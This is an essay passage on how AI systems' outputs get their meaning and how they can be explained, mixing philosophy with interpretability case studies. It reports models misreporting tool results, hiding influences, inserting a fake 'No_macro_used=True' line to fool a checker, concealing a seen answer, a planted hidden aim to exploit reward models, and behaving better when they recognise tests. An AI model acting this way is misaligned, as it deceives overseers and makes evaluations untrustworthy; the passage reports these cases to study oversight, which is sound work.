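Networks also change after people start using them. Cappelen and Dever describe a bank that trains a program to identify loans whose borrowers will default. The bank later notices that some mistakes cost much more than others, so it retrains the program using the money that each mistake loses. Suppose that 100 borrowers in a test default, 20 on large loans and 80 on small ones:

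| | Before retraining | After retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Large defaults flagged, out of 20 | 10 | 19 |
| Small defaults flagged, out of 80 | 70 | 30 |
| Sound loans flagged | 20 | 20 |
| Errors if a flag means "will default" | **40** | 71 |
| Errors if a flag means "will default on a large loan" | 100 | **51** |

If the program is still a default detector, retraining has made it much worse. But Cappelen and Dever suggest that it may have become a detector of costly defaults, in which case retraining has improved it and its error rate hasn't really gone up.

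Cappelen and Dever then suppose that the bank uses its overall financial health as the feedback. Profits rise, but nobody knows what the program now detects in an application. They object to reading a positive output as simply "this loan will improve the bank's finances", because that confuses what the program detects with why it detects it. If a human adviser had found a successful rule for choosing loans and described it only as "I pick the ones that help the bank", we would think the adviser was hiding the rule. The objection is persuasive for the program's internal states, which must respond to something in the application, but less so for the output, because a recommendation can mean "this loan will help the bank" whatever the reasons behind it.

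Another of their examples is a cancer detector that keeps adjusting itself to patterns in new patients' data. After some years, its outputs no longer match many of its original training labels. It may have become better at detecting cancer than the doctors who supplied the labels, come to detect a category more medically useful than cancer, or drifted to a combination of blood measurements that interests no one. Its present weights and outputs could help show which of these has happened, but not whether its outputs are still about cancer.

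One possible rule, from Evans, is that a name refers to the main source of the information people associate with it. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village. Years later a stranger arrives, and the villagers mistake him for Turnip. At first the name refers to the man who left, but as the villagers learn more about the newcomer, it comes to refer to the newcomer instead. Cappelen and Dever apply this rule to a program that forecasts the American economy and gradually comes to rely mostly on data from California. They think its forecasts might then be about California, depending partly on what its users want to know.

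A rule based on correction seems to fit these cases better. An output keeps its content as long as people, or the training process, keep correcting it by the same standard, and its content changes once a new standard has reshaped the system or become the reason for keeping the system. The loan program's flags changed in content because the bank replaced one standard with another. If doctors still check the cancer detector against biopsies, its outputs are still about cancer, however much its weights have changed. If it has drifted, it is a bad cancer detector. If people check the economic forecasts against national figures, a program that relies too heavily on California is making mistakes about the United States.

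The rule also covers a program that Cappelen and Dever imagine, which recognises eider ducks but was never trained on photographs of them. Another program made it by taking a network that recognised Pacific black ducks and adjusting the weights to fit a description of an eider's colouring. Its outputs are plausibly about eiders because the weights were adjusted to fit eiders and users will judge the results by the same standard.

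The rule is vague where standards change slowly or differ between users. If half the clinics that use a cancer detector check it against biopsies and the other half against surgeons' decisions, the rule doesn't determine the meaning of an update based on both. Cappelen and Dever find it plausible that many such questions have no answer yet, and that the answers will depend on how communities decide to talk about these systems as they become more established.

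## What each direction of explanation gives and costs

People want explanations of AI systems for different purposes. SmartCredit's engineers want to predict its scores and correct its faults. The bank wants to know whether a score is accurate, and Lucie wants to know why the bank turned her down. A regulator may want to check that nobody trained the program to pursue a hidden aim. Each purpose requires facts about both the system's internal workings and its surroundings, but in different proportions.

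| Job | Facts needed | How to get them | What goes wrong with internal facts alone | What goes wrong with outside facts alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict behaviour | The weights and the likely inputs | Run the network; study who will use it | Nobody knows which inputs will arrive | Networks with similar histories may treat a new input differently |
| Change behaviour | Which states produce it, and why training produced them | Interventions; searches of the training data | A repair may leave the cause in the data | Engineers don't know what to search for |
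| Judge whether a state is true or mistaken | What the state is about, and the facts about that thing | Training labels, the system's purpose, independent checks | There is no standard of correctness | Nobody knows which state was active |
| Give reasons to a person affected | What the output claims, what produced it, and whether that is a good reason | Altered inputs, interventions, lending rules | The person gets a cause but no justification | The justification may have played no part |
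| Check for hidden aims | What the system pursues, including when it seems unobserved | Descriptions of activations, training data, tests | The descriptions may be false | The relevant data may be missing or hard to find |

### Predicting, repairing and judging

Anyone who has SmartCredit's weights and Lucie's file can compute her score without knowing what the score means. To predict how many people the bank will turn down next month, they would also need to know who will apply. Chalmers accepts that an explanation in terms of a system's algorithm will often predict its behaviour better than one in terms of its beliefs and goals. But the algorithm may be too complicated for people to follow, it doesn't give the system's reasons for acting, and it can hide what different cases have in common. For example, two chess programs with very different code may both give up a pawn to protect the king,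 because both aim to win.

Chalmers therefore calls himself an explanatory pluralist, meaning he thinks the same thing usually has several explanations. Pluralism makes it easier to use vertical and horizontal explanations together, but it doesn't settle the dispute about content, because externalists and internalists can both be pluralists.

Engineers often need both kinds of facts to trace a fault. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) gives an example from Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6. Early versions sometimes answered an English prompt in Russian or another language. One such prompt mentioned vodka, but the model's activations already seemed to concern Russian before it reached that word, and it still answered in Russian when the researchers changed "vodka" to "champagne". The activations led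 the researchers to suspect that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in its original language. They later found such examples in the training data, which showed where the fault came from.

We also need to know the setting to judge whether a model has made a mistake. In another test, researchers asked Opus 4.6 to use a program to calculate a sum whose answer was 491, but they had rigged the program to return 492. The model answered 491 and didn't mention the difference. Inside it, a component for numbers ending in 91 had been active since the model read the sum, and it outweighed a component for numbers ending in 92. This explains where 491 came from, but not whether it was a mistake. The instructions told the model to report results accurately, so 491 was a false report of what the program returned, even though it was the correct answer to the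 sum.

### What Lucie can ask for

In Cappelen and Dever's example, Lucie asks why she got a low score because she wants to know what to change before she applies again, and because she doesn't want to feel that the bank treated her capriciously. They connect her case with the European Union's 2018 data protection regulation, which they describe as creating a "right to explanation". But they admit that their theory falls short of "giving Lucie a procedure for getting a justification". If it succeeds, it explains how SmartCredit's output can mean that she is high risk, but not why she is.

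They still regard it as a necessary first step. Lucie can ask the program to justify a claim only if it has made one, and any reasons it offers must also have content. The first point is sound, but the second is less certain because, as they acknowledge in a footnote, some philosophers think that reasons for an action are simply facts. Lucie's missed payments could be a reason to refuse her a loan even if nothing in SmartCredit represented them, and the bank could tell her so.

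Cappelen and Dever also leave open which kind of reason Lucie should get. Philosophers distinguish normative reasons, which count in favour of an action, from motivating reasons, which a person acts on, and explanatory reasons, which explain why the person acted. If John punches Peter for betraying him, the betrayal is John's motivating reason. The explanatory reason is that John knows about the betrayal, since he wouldn't have punched Peter otherwise.

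Suppose the bank refuses anyone who scores below 600. Lucie has missed three payments, and she follows several fans of French film on Twitter. The bank runs SmartCredit again on altered copies of her file. Removing only the missed payments raises her score from 550 to 560, while removing only the film fans she follows raises it to 640. The missed payments are a normative reason to turn her down, but they hardly affected the score. If the bank gives them as its explanation, Lucie will start paying her bills on time and still be refused.

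The bank can discover this without looking inside the program. But Lucie's file has about 100,000 entries, and her score may depend on combinations of them. There are nearly 5 billion pairs alone. An engineer who can trace which internal states lowered the score would know which entries to test first.

### Unnecessary or irrelevant

Cappelen and Dever's strongest claim about explanation comes on the last page of their book. The argument can be set out in four steps:

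1. People have long explained and justified decisions without knowing how their brains compute.
2. So nobody needs to know a system's internal computations to explain its decisions.
3. So those computations are irrelevant to explaining its decisions.
4. So it is a mistake to try to make AI explainable by investigating the network.

They call the move to step 3 "exceedingly tempting" without quite asserting it, but then conclude that the internalist approach "is bound to fail".

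Step 2 is true of people, but when we explain each other we rely on shared needs, senses and upbringing, and we can usually ask people what they were thinking. The step carries over to AI only if we can replace these aids. Cappelen and Dever themselves describe AI systems as more alien than the aliens of science fiction, and SmartCredit can't answer questions. Still, the bank's experiment with Lucie's file shows that some explanations of an AI system's decisions require no knowledge of its internal structure.

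Step 3 doesn't follow from step 2. Suppose a cautious accountant begins to gamble with clients' money and says he has spotted an opportunity. We don't normally need a brain scan to explain an investment, but if a scan found a tumour that affects his judgement, it would be relevant. Facts about his brain matter here because the ordinary explanation has failed, and we should expect ordinary explanations to fail more often with an unfamiliar system.

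Ordinary explanations also refer to internal states, though not to neurons. When we say that John punched Peter because he knew about the betrayal, we attribute a state to John and claim that it made a difference. Externalists can say that the state is about Peter because of John's past dealings with him, but that doesn't settle whether it caused the punch. Similarly, SmartCredit's training history may fix the content of two states, one about missed payments and the other about film fans, but which of them lowered Lucie's score depends on the connections inside the program.

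### What models leave out of their own accounts

We can ask a chatbot why it gave an answer, and many chatbots also write out intermediate steps, known as a chain of thought, before answering. Chalmers points out that these steps are in ordinary sentences, so they could be a convenient record of a model's reasoning. But they are often inaccurate, leave out a lot, and are only useful for systems that reason this way. He cites 2023 work by Miles Turpin and colleagues, who found that models' written reasoning often gave false reasons for their answers.

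Researchers later found influences on models' behaviour that the models didn't mention. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 emails designed to trick it into blackmail. According to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it's being tested*, internal components that seemed to concern artificial or test-like situations became active. When the researchers suppressed these components, the model mentioned tests much less often, and in some cases it misbehaved more. Anthropic concluded that recognising tests influenced some of the model's behaviour "even when not explicitly verbalized".

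In a simpler case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues (2026) asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number between 0 and 100, and it always gave one. When they added a line of code to its instructions implying that even numbers would earn a reward, it nearly always gave an even number, such as 42, and never mentioned the reward.

Removing the line of code is enough to show that it influenced the answer, without looking inside the model. But the line also contains a test for even numbers, which might have prompted an even answer without the model treating the line as a reward. To check, the researchers changed the model's activations to correspond to a penalty for even numbers. The model then gave odd numbers much more often, and a random change of the same kind had less effect. This supports the reward explanation, although the model's behaviour in this test was sensitive to the exact prompt.

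These models left out an influence. Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model from 2026, also wrote something false. During training, it had to complete a task without macros, which are small automated scripts. It used them anyway and added a line that did nothing, "No_macro_used=True", to its program. Anthropic found that descriptions of its activations referred to misleading a checker, while its written output didn't mention a checker. The researchers didn't test whether these activations caused the false line.

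Written reasoning can also be revealing. In another episode, Mythos Preview accidentally saw the answer to a problem it was supposed to solve. It submitted the answer without disclosing that it had seen it, but wrote in its reasoning that its margin of error should look "tight but not implausibly tight". Investigators may not be able to rely on such remarks for long. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1 ranks that model among the most capable the company has tested at controlling what it writes in its reasoning, and treats this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

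### Logging beliefs and goals

Chalmers proposes thought logging, which would record a system's beliefs and goals based on its computations instead of its own account. The log would be more useful with reason logging, which would show which earlier entries led to a later one, and mechanism logging, which would show which internal states were responsible for it. In the log below, the attitudes and contents follow Chalmers's example of a chess program, and the last two columns are invented.

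| Entry | Attitude | Content | Reasons | Mechanism |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Goal | I win this game | – | Pattern A, layer 10 |
| 2 | Judgement, probability 0.8 | If I move my queen to f8, I will win | – | Pattern B, layer 14 |
| 3 | Goal | I move my queen to f8 | Entries 1 and 2 | Pattern C, layer 20 |

The log has to record attitudes as well as contents. If a credit program represents that banks often refuse loans to members of some group, it matters a great deal whether the program believes this or has it as a goal. Chalmers uses "belief" and "goal" broadly enough to cover a thermostat, which is set to one temperature and registers another, so the proposal doesn't assume that AI systems have minds.

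A complete log of a system's attitudes is probably impossible. Anyone who believes that it's raining arguably also believes that either it's raining or Paris is in Peru, along with endless other statements of this kind. Chalmers suggests logging only active or important attitudes. He also thinks we would ideally derive the log from a complete theory of content, which nobody has.

Existing methods each provide part of a log. Interventions on facts handle one claim at a time, and a probe requires the investigator to choose the property in advance. Sparse autoencoders can find unexpected concepts, but they don't show how the active concepts combine into claims. If "Greg", "Ana", "Italy" and "Peru" are all active, we still don't know who lives where. Jiahai Feng and colleagues addressed this in 2024 with one probe for names, another for countries and a third that detects which name the model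 has linked with which country. Together, the probes can produce a claim such as "Greg lives in Italy", but only about relations the researchers chose.

The natural language autoencoders that Fraser-Taliente and colleagues developed come closer to an open-ended log. One copy of a model describes activations in English, and a second copy tries to rebuild them from the description alone. The rebuilt activations accounted for 60 to 80 per cent of the variation in the originals. To discourage the two copies from developing a private code, the researchers first trained both on ordinary summaries of texts. They also shuffled the descriptions, paraphrased them and translated them into French. These changes made the rebuilt activations only slightly less accurate, although translation would probably have destroyed a private code.

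But the descriptions often contain false details. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a source that the text never mentioned. Claims about the general theme were more often right, as were claims that recurred in descriptions of neighbouring words. The researchers could only check claims about the text, because nobody can look up what a model believes.

### Three ways to allow for surroundings

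If externalists are right, a program that sees only a system's computations doesn't have enough information to write the log. Chalmers considers three ways to deal with this. Suppose an AI agent manages a company's files and forms the goal of deleting the company's customer records. An exact copy of the agent forms the same goal in a test, where the company and customers are invented. The agent and its copy have the same activations.

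One option is to *add facts about the environment* to the logs. The first log would then list deleting real people's records as the agent's goal, and the second would list deleting files the testers made up. Of the three options, this one most helps someone who wants to know whether an agent's beliefs are true or whom it might harm. But Chalmers notes that it isn't obvious in advance which environmental facts to include, and some may be unknown. Someone who downloads a model may never find out what its training labels meant, and a monitoring program that reads only activations couldn't write such a log.

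One option is to settle for *narrow content*, which depends only on internal states. Both logs would then read roughly "delete the files in this folder, which seem to be a company's customer records". This is enough to predict that both agents will give the same command, and Chalmers thinks narrow content may serve many of the purposes of interpretability. But the logs would no longer show whose records are at risk, or that one agent is mistaken about where it is. They would also be hard to write, since words like "company" may have wide contents.

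The third option is to mix the two, using environmental facts where they are available and relatively narrow descriptions elsewhere. This is the most practical choice, but two log entries with the same wording might be different kinds of claim, depending on what the investigator knew. An entry might also change because someone found an old document, even though nothing in the system had changed. Investigators could reduce the confusion by recording which outside facts they used for each entry.

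### Searching for a hidden aim

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tested both directions of explanation on a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 in which other researchers had planted an aim. The model's early training text included invented documents about an academic paper that listed 52 errors supposedly made by reward models, the networks that score answers during training. One was a preference for recipes with chocolate. Later training taught the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide that it was doing so.

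AI agents then investigated the model with different sets of tools. Agents that could read descriptions of its activations could identify the aim without any training data. Typically, an agent asked for a recipe, noticed the chocolate, and found a description of this as a known bias of reward models. Agents that could search the early training text didn't need the descriptions, because they often found the invented paper almost immediately. Agents with access to all the training data did worse than those with only the early text, apparently because they expected the cause to be in the later stages and mostly searched there.

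Either direction can find a hidden aim on its own, but either can also miss it. Descriptions from a later layer of the model mentioned some of its habits but not the reward models behind them, so failing to find a hidden aim in one layer is weak evidence that there isn't one. The network that wrote the descriptions had started as a copy of the model under investigation, so it had already learned from the invented documents. The researchers could tell which agents had succeeded only because they already knew the planted aim. In a real audit nobody knows the answer in advance, and Chalmers warns that a sophisticated system could find ways to evade thought logging.

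### A pattern labelled "test awareness"

If a model behaves well only when it recognises a test, its test results are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Fortune (2025) reports that Apollo Research, an outside organisation that tested Sonnet 4.5, couldn't rule out that the model's low rates of deception were "at least partially driven by its evaluation awareness."

Anthropic investigated the same question for Mythos Preview in the model's system card, a published report on its tests. Using an early version of the model, the researchers took four steps:

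1. An automated process wrote pairs of similar prompts. In one prompt of each pair, an agent recognises that someone is testing it, and in the other it doesn't.
2. The researchers recorded the model's activations on both and subtracted one set from the other. They labelled the resulting direction "Test Awareness". They made two more directions in the same way, one for being monitored and one for behaving differently when observed.
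3. They weakened these directions while the model went through automated audits, in which another AI system sets up situations that might lead it to misbehave.
4. As a control, they repeated the audits with directions made from unrelated pairs, such as a train arriving and a train leaving.

Weakening the test-related directions made the model mention tests less often and misbehave moderately more. The largest increase was in cooperation with people who wanted to misuse it. Deception rose only slightly, and no conversation scored above 4 out of 10 for it. The altered model still misbehaved less overall than the unaltered Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. These results suggest that recognising tests made the model look somewhat better behaved than it was, but didn't account for its advantage over earlier models.

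The researchers also used descriptions of the finished model's activations to look for signs of test awareness. After removing audits that openly mentioned testing, they found that 7.6 per cent of the model's turns showed awareness of a test, usually without saying so, and another 9.4 per cent were ambiguous. Only seven of about 2,700 turns from Anthropic's own everyday use of the model for programming showed any such awareness. Anthropic notes that the rate could be higher in real situations with more at stake.

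| Part of the conclusion | Internal facts | Facts about data, labels and setting |
|---|---|---|
| The model has a pattern for being tested | Its activations differ between the two sets of prompts | The prompts describe agents that do or don't recognise a test |
| The model shows more awareness in audits than in ordinary use | Descriptions of its activations in both | Which conversations were audits, and what sort of ordinary use the researchers sampled |
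| The pattern affects behaviour | Weakening it changes outputs more than weakening the control directions does | What the graders count as misbehaviour |
| The altered model still does better than earlier ones | What it does with the pattern weakened | How earlier models scored, and whether the audits were comparable |
| The result applies to the released model in public use | How similar its internal states are to the early version's | Whether the audits resemble what the public will ask |

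The label in the first row needs the most care because a direction that separates these prompts might represent that someone is testing the model, that the text is about tests, or that something about the situation is suspicious. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found signs of test awareness in 2 of 50 ordinary programming conversations with Opus 4.6, and both were about designing tests. If the direction partly represents suspicion, weakening it could make the model more willing to help people misuse it, even if the model never behaves better because it is being tested. The sentences about trains don't rule this out, because they have nothing to do with suspicion. A more informative control would compare honest requests with manipulative ones without mentioning tests.

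Even when a model's activations are labeled correctly, they don't show whether what the model represents is true. In one audit, a simulated credit union customer asked questions that suggested a risk of suicide. Mythos Preview responded with concern and offered a crisis line, while the description of its activations identified the conversation as a safety test, which it was. If a real customer had typed exactly the same words, the model would have had the same activations, but it would have mistaken a person in danger for a test.

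The comparison with earlier models is probably fairer than it looks. The researchers weakened Mythos Preview's awareness of being tested but left Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6 unaltered. If those two models also behaved better when they recognised a test, the comparison favoured them, and Mythos Preview still did better.

Anthropic's later reports still use both kinds of evidence. The *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, from June, finds that the model's internal states can largely distinguish tests from real use, and that this has had only modest effects on its behaviour so far. In its September report on Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low", citing recent disclosures about what models had done during cybersecurity tests.
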